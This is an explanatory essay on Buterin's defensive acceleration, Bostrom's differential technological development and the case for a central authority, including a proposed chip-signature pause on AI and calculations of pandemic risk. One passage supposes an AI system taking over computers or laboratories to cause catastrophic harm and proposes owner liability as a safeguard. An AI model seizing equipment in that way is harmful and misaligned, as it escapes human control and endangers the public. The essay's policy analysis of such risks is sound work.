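Suppose that establishing an authority carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic war, and that the authority then prevents every other catastrophe. If the world would otherwise face a 1 percent risk each year, the authority would reduce the total risk over any period longer than about ten years, because the yearly risks would add up to more than 10 percent. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, reaching 10 percent would take about a century. The calculation leaves out the chance of permanent tyranny,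 which would make the authority look worse. States could lower the risk of war by agreeing to equal limits, but they would need a way to verify them.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which he proposed in 2023, partly in response to plans that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power", as the cryptocurrency news site Unchained quotes him. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make defense easier without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks free societies do best when defense is easy. When it is hard, he expects a period of general conflict and then "rule by the strongest".

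*d/acc* covers four areas:

| Area | Technologies Buterin names |
|---|---|
| Biological | Air filtering, cheap air testers, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines |
| Physical | Solar power and batteries, which let communities survive without a central grid |
| Cyber | Formal verification, secure hardware, software that isolates programs from one another |
| Information | Prediction markets, and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to posts |

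An older idea, differential technological development, is less concerned with who holds power. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Even if every possible invention will eventually appear, the order still matters. If a new weapon creates a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each month until a defense exists, the total risk is 52 percent when the defense arrives three years after the weapon, and 22 percent when it arrives after one year. Bostrom recommends more work on detecting outbreaks and secret weapons programs, and none on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to build.

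Defenders could get protective technology first in several ways. Governments and donors can pay for it before there is a market. Buterin emphasizes this funding because he wants vaccines and security tools to be open for anyone to copy, which makes them harder to sell at a profit. He also suggests making the owners of computers or laboratories legally liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it beforehand. AI companies can also give defenders early access to new models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This fits the "defensive" part of Buterin's proposal better than the "democratic" part, because the company decides who counts as a defender.

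BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Cautions Over AI Totalitarian Future, Offers Alternative Approach* describes Buterin's 2023 proposal as a call both to slow risky technologies and to speed up safe ones. Buterin later admitted that his appeals for slowing had been vague. The objection he found most convincing was that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build defenses.

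In 2025 he proposed a way to pause AI. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the three bodies couldn't exempt a favored country.

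This is also a central authority, but a very limited one. It could stop everyone's large AI projects but couldn't keep advanced AI for itself, unlike the monopoly the forum writer expects. Buterin considers liability and the pause temporary, because he expects that anything a supercomputer can do will be possible on a laptop about five years later.

### Can inventions keep the peace?

The blogger who warned of a "cult of the defensive" in 2026 is skeptical of "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety mostly comes from inventing better defenses. Defenses such as missile shields, or the walls around his imaginary nation Countryland, can make an attack more tempting. Protection against one enemy can also cause trouble with another. If Nationplace stockpiles equipment to defend itself against Countryland, its exposed neighbor Stateground may become frightened and buy offensive weapons.

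The blogger therefore thinks people worried about AI and biotechnology spend too much effort on inventions and too little on political institutions that build alliances, investigate threats and stop attackers. Countryland might do better to ally with Stateground than to build any wall.

He still considers some defensive technology very promising, especially in biology, provided that governments plan its use carefully. His objections are strongest for conflicts between states, where either side could be the attacker. When a lone terrorist tries to start an epidemic, everyone knows who the defender is, and better protection for the public is unlikely to provoke a rival.

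One good reply is that many of these risks disappear when rivals share a defense, as they easily could with software patches and cheap air filters. Governments are unlikely to share missile shields, though. Another reply is that political institutions are unreliable too. Bostrom points out that the superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. Buterin doesn't rely on inventions alone either, since he also proposes liability and a pause.

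Other critics doubt that defenses can keep up. *reply to vitalik on d acc*, an online post, argues that while AI is improving rapidly, a small difference in intelligence could produce a very large difference in offensive power. This argument is serious because a defender who falls briefly behind might not get another chance. The post also argues that blowing up a region has always been easier than keeping it in order. This argument is weaker because an attacker also has to reach its target, and defenders can hide, move or spread out.

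### A pathogen that five people could make

Bostrom describes a technology with which five people of moderate skill, working for a year, could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. If twenty groups tried this every year, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed in a given year would be 64 percent.

To reduce this risk to 1 percent a year, police would have to stop 99 percent of the attempts. Even then, the risk over fifty years would be about 40 percent. They would also have to work everywhere. If one of the twenty groups operated in a country that refused to take part, it alone would create a 5 percent yearly risk. The case for a central authority therefore depends on nearly perfect policing, nearly universal coverage and rulers who don't abuse their power.

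Defenses could work without finding the attackers. In a story about a pandemic in 2042, Buterin imagines that filtered air has already reduced transmission, and that 60 percent of people wear masks when an air tester detects the virus and stay home if they are infected. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, filters halve that number, and the precautions prevent 90 percent of the infections that the people who take them would otherwise pass on:

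4 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.92

The outbreak dies out even though 40 percent of people take no precautions, but a much more contagious disease would still spread.

The forum writer argues that defenders will always be at a disadvantage because launching two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several. This is a good point about vaccines and hospital beds, but clean air works against two airborne diseases as well as against one. If the defenses can contain a pathogen, repeated releases of it will fail, but a single release of one they can't contain may be enough to succeed. The case for defense therefore depends on no such pathogen being within the attackers' reach, and on the equipment already being in place in poor countries as well as rich ones.

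The two responses can also work together. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make all synthetic DNA, and that laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. If such measures stopped 90 percent of attempts and defenses contained 90 percent of the remaining outbreaks, the expected number of catastrophes would fall from one a year to one a century. This is about as good as having police who stop 99 percent of attempts, and nobody would have to wear a freedom tag. But if the technology became so easy to use that 2,000 groups tried each year instead of 20, the same measures would again allow about one catastrophe a year.
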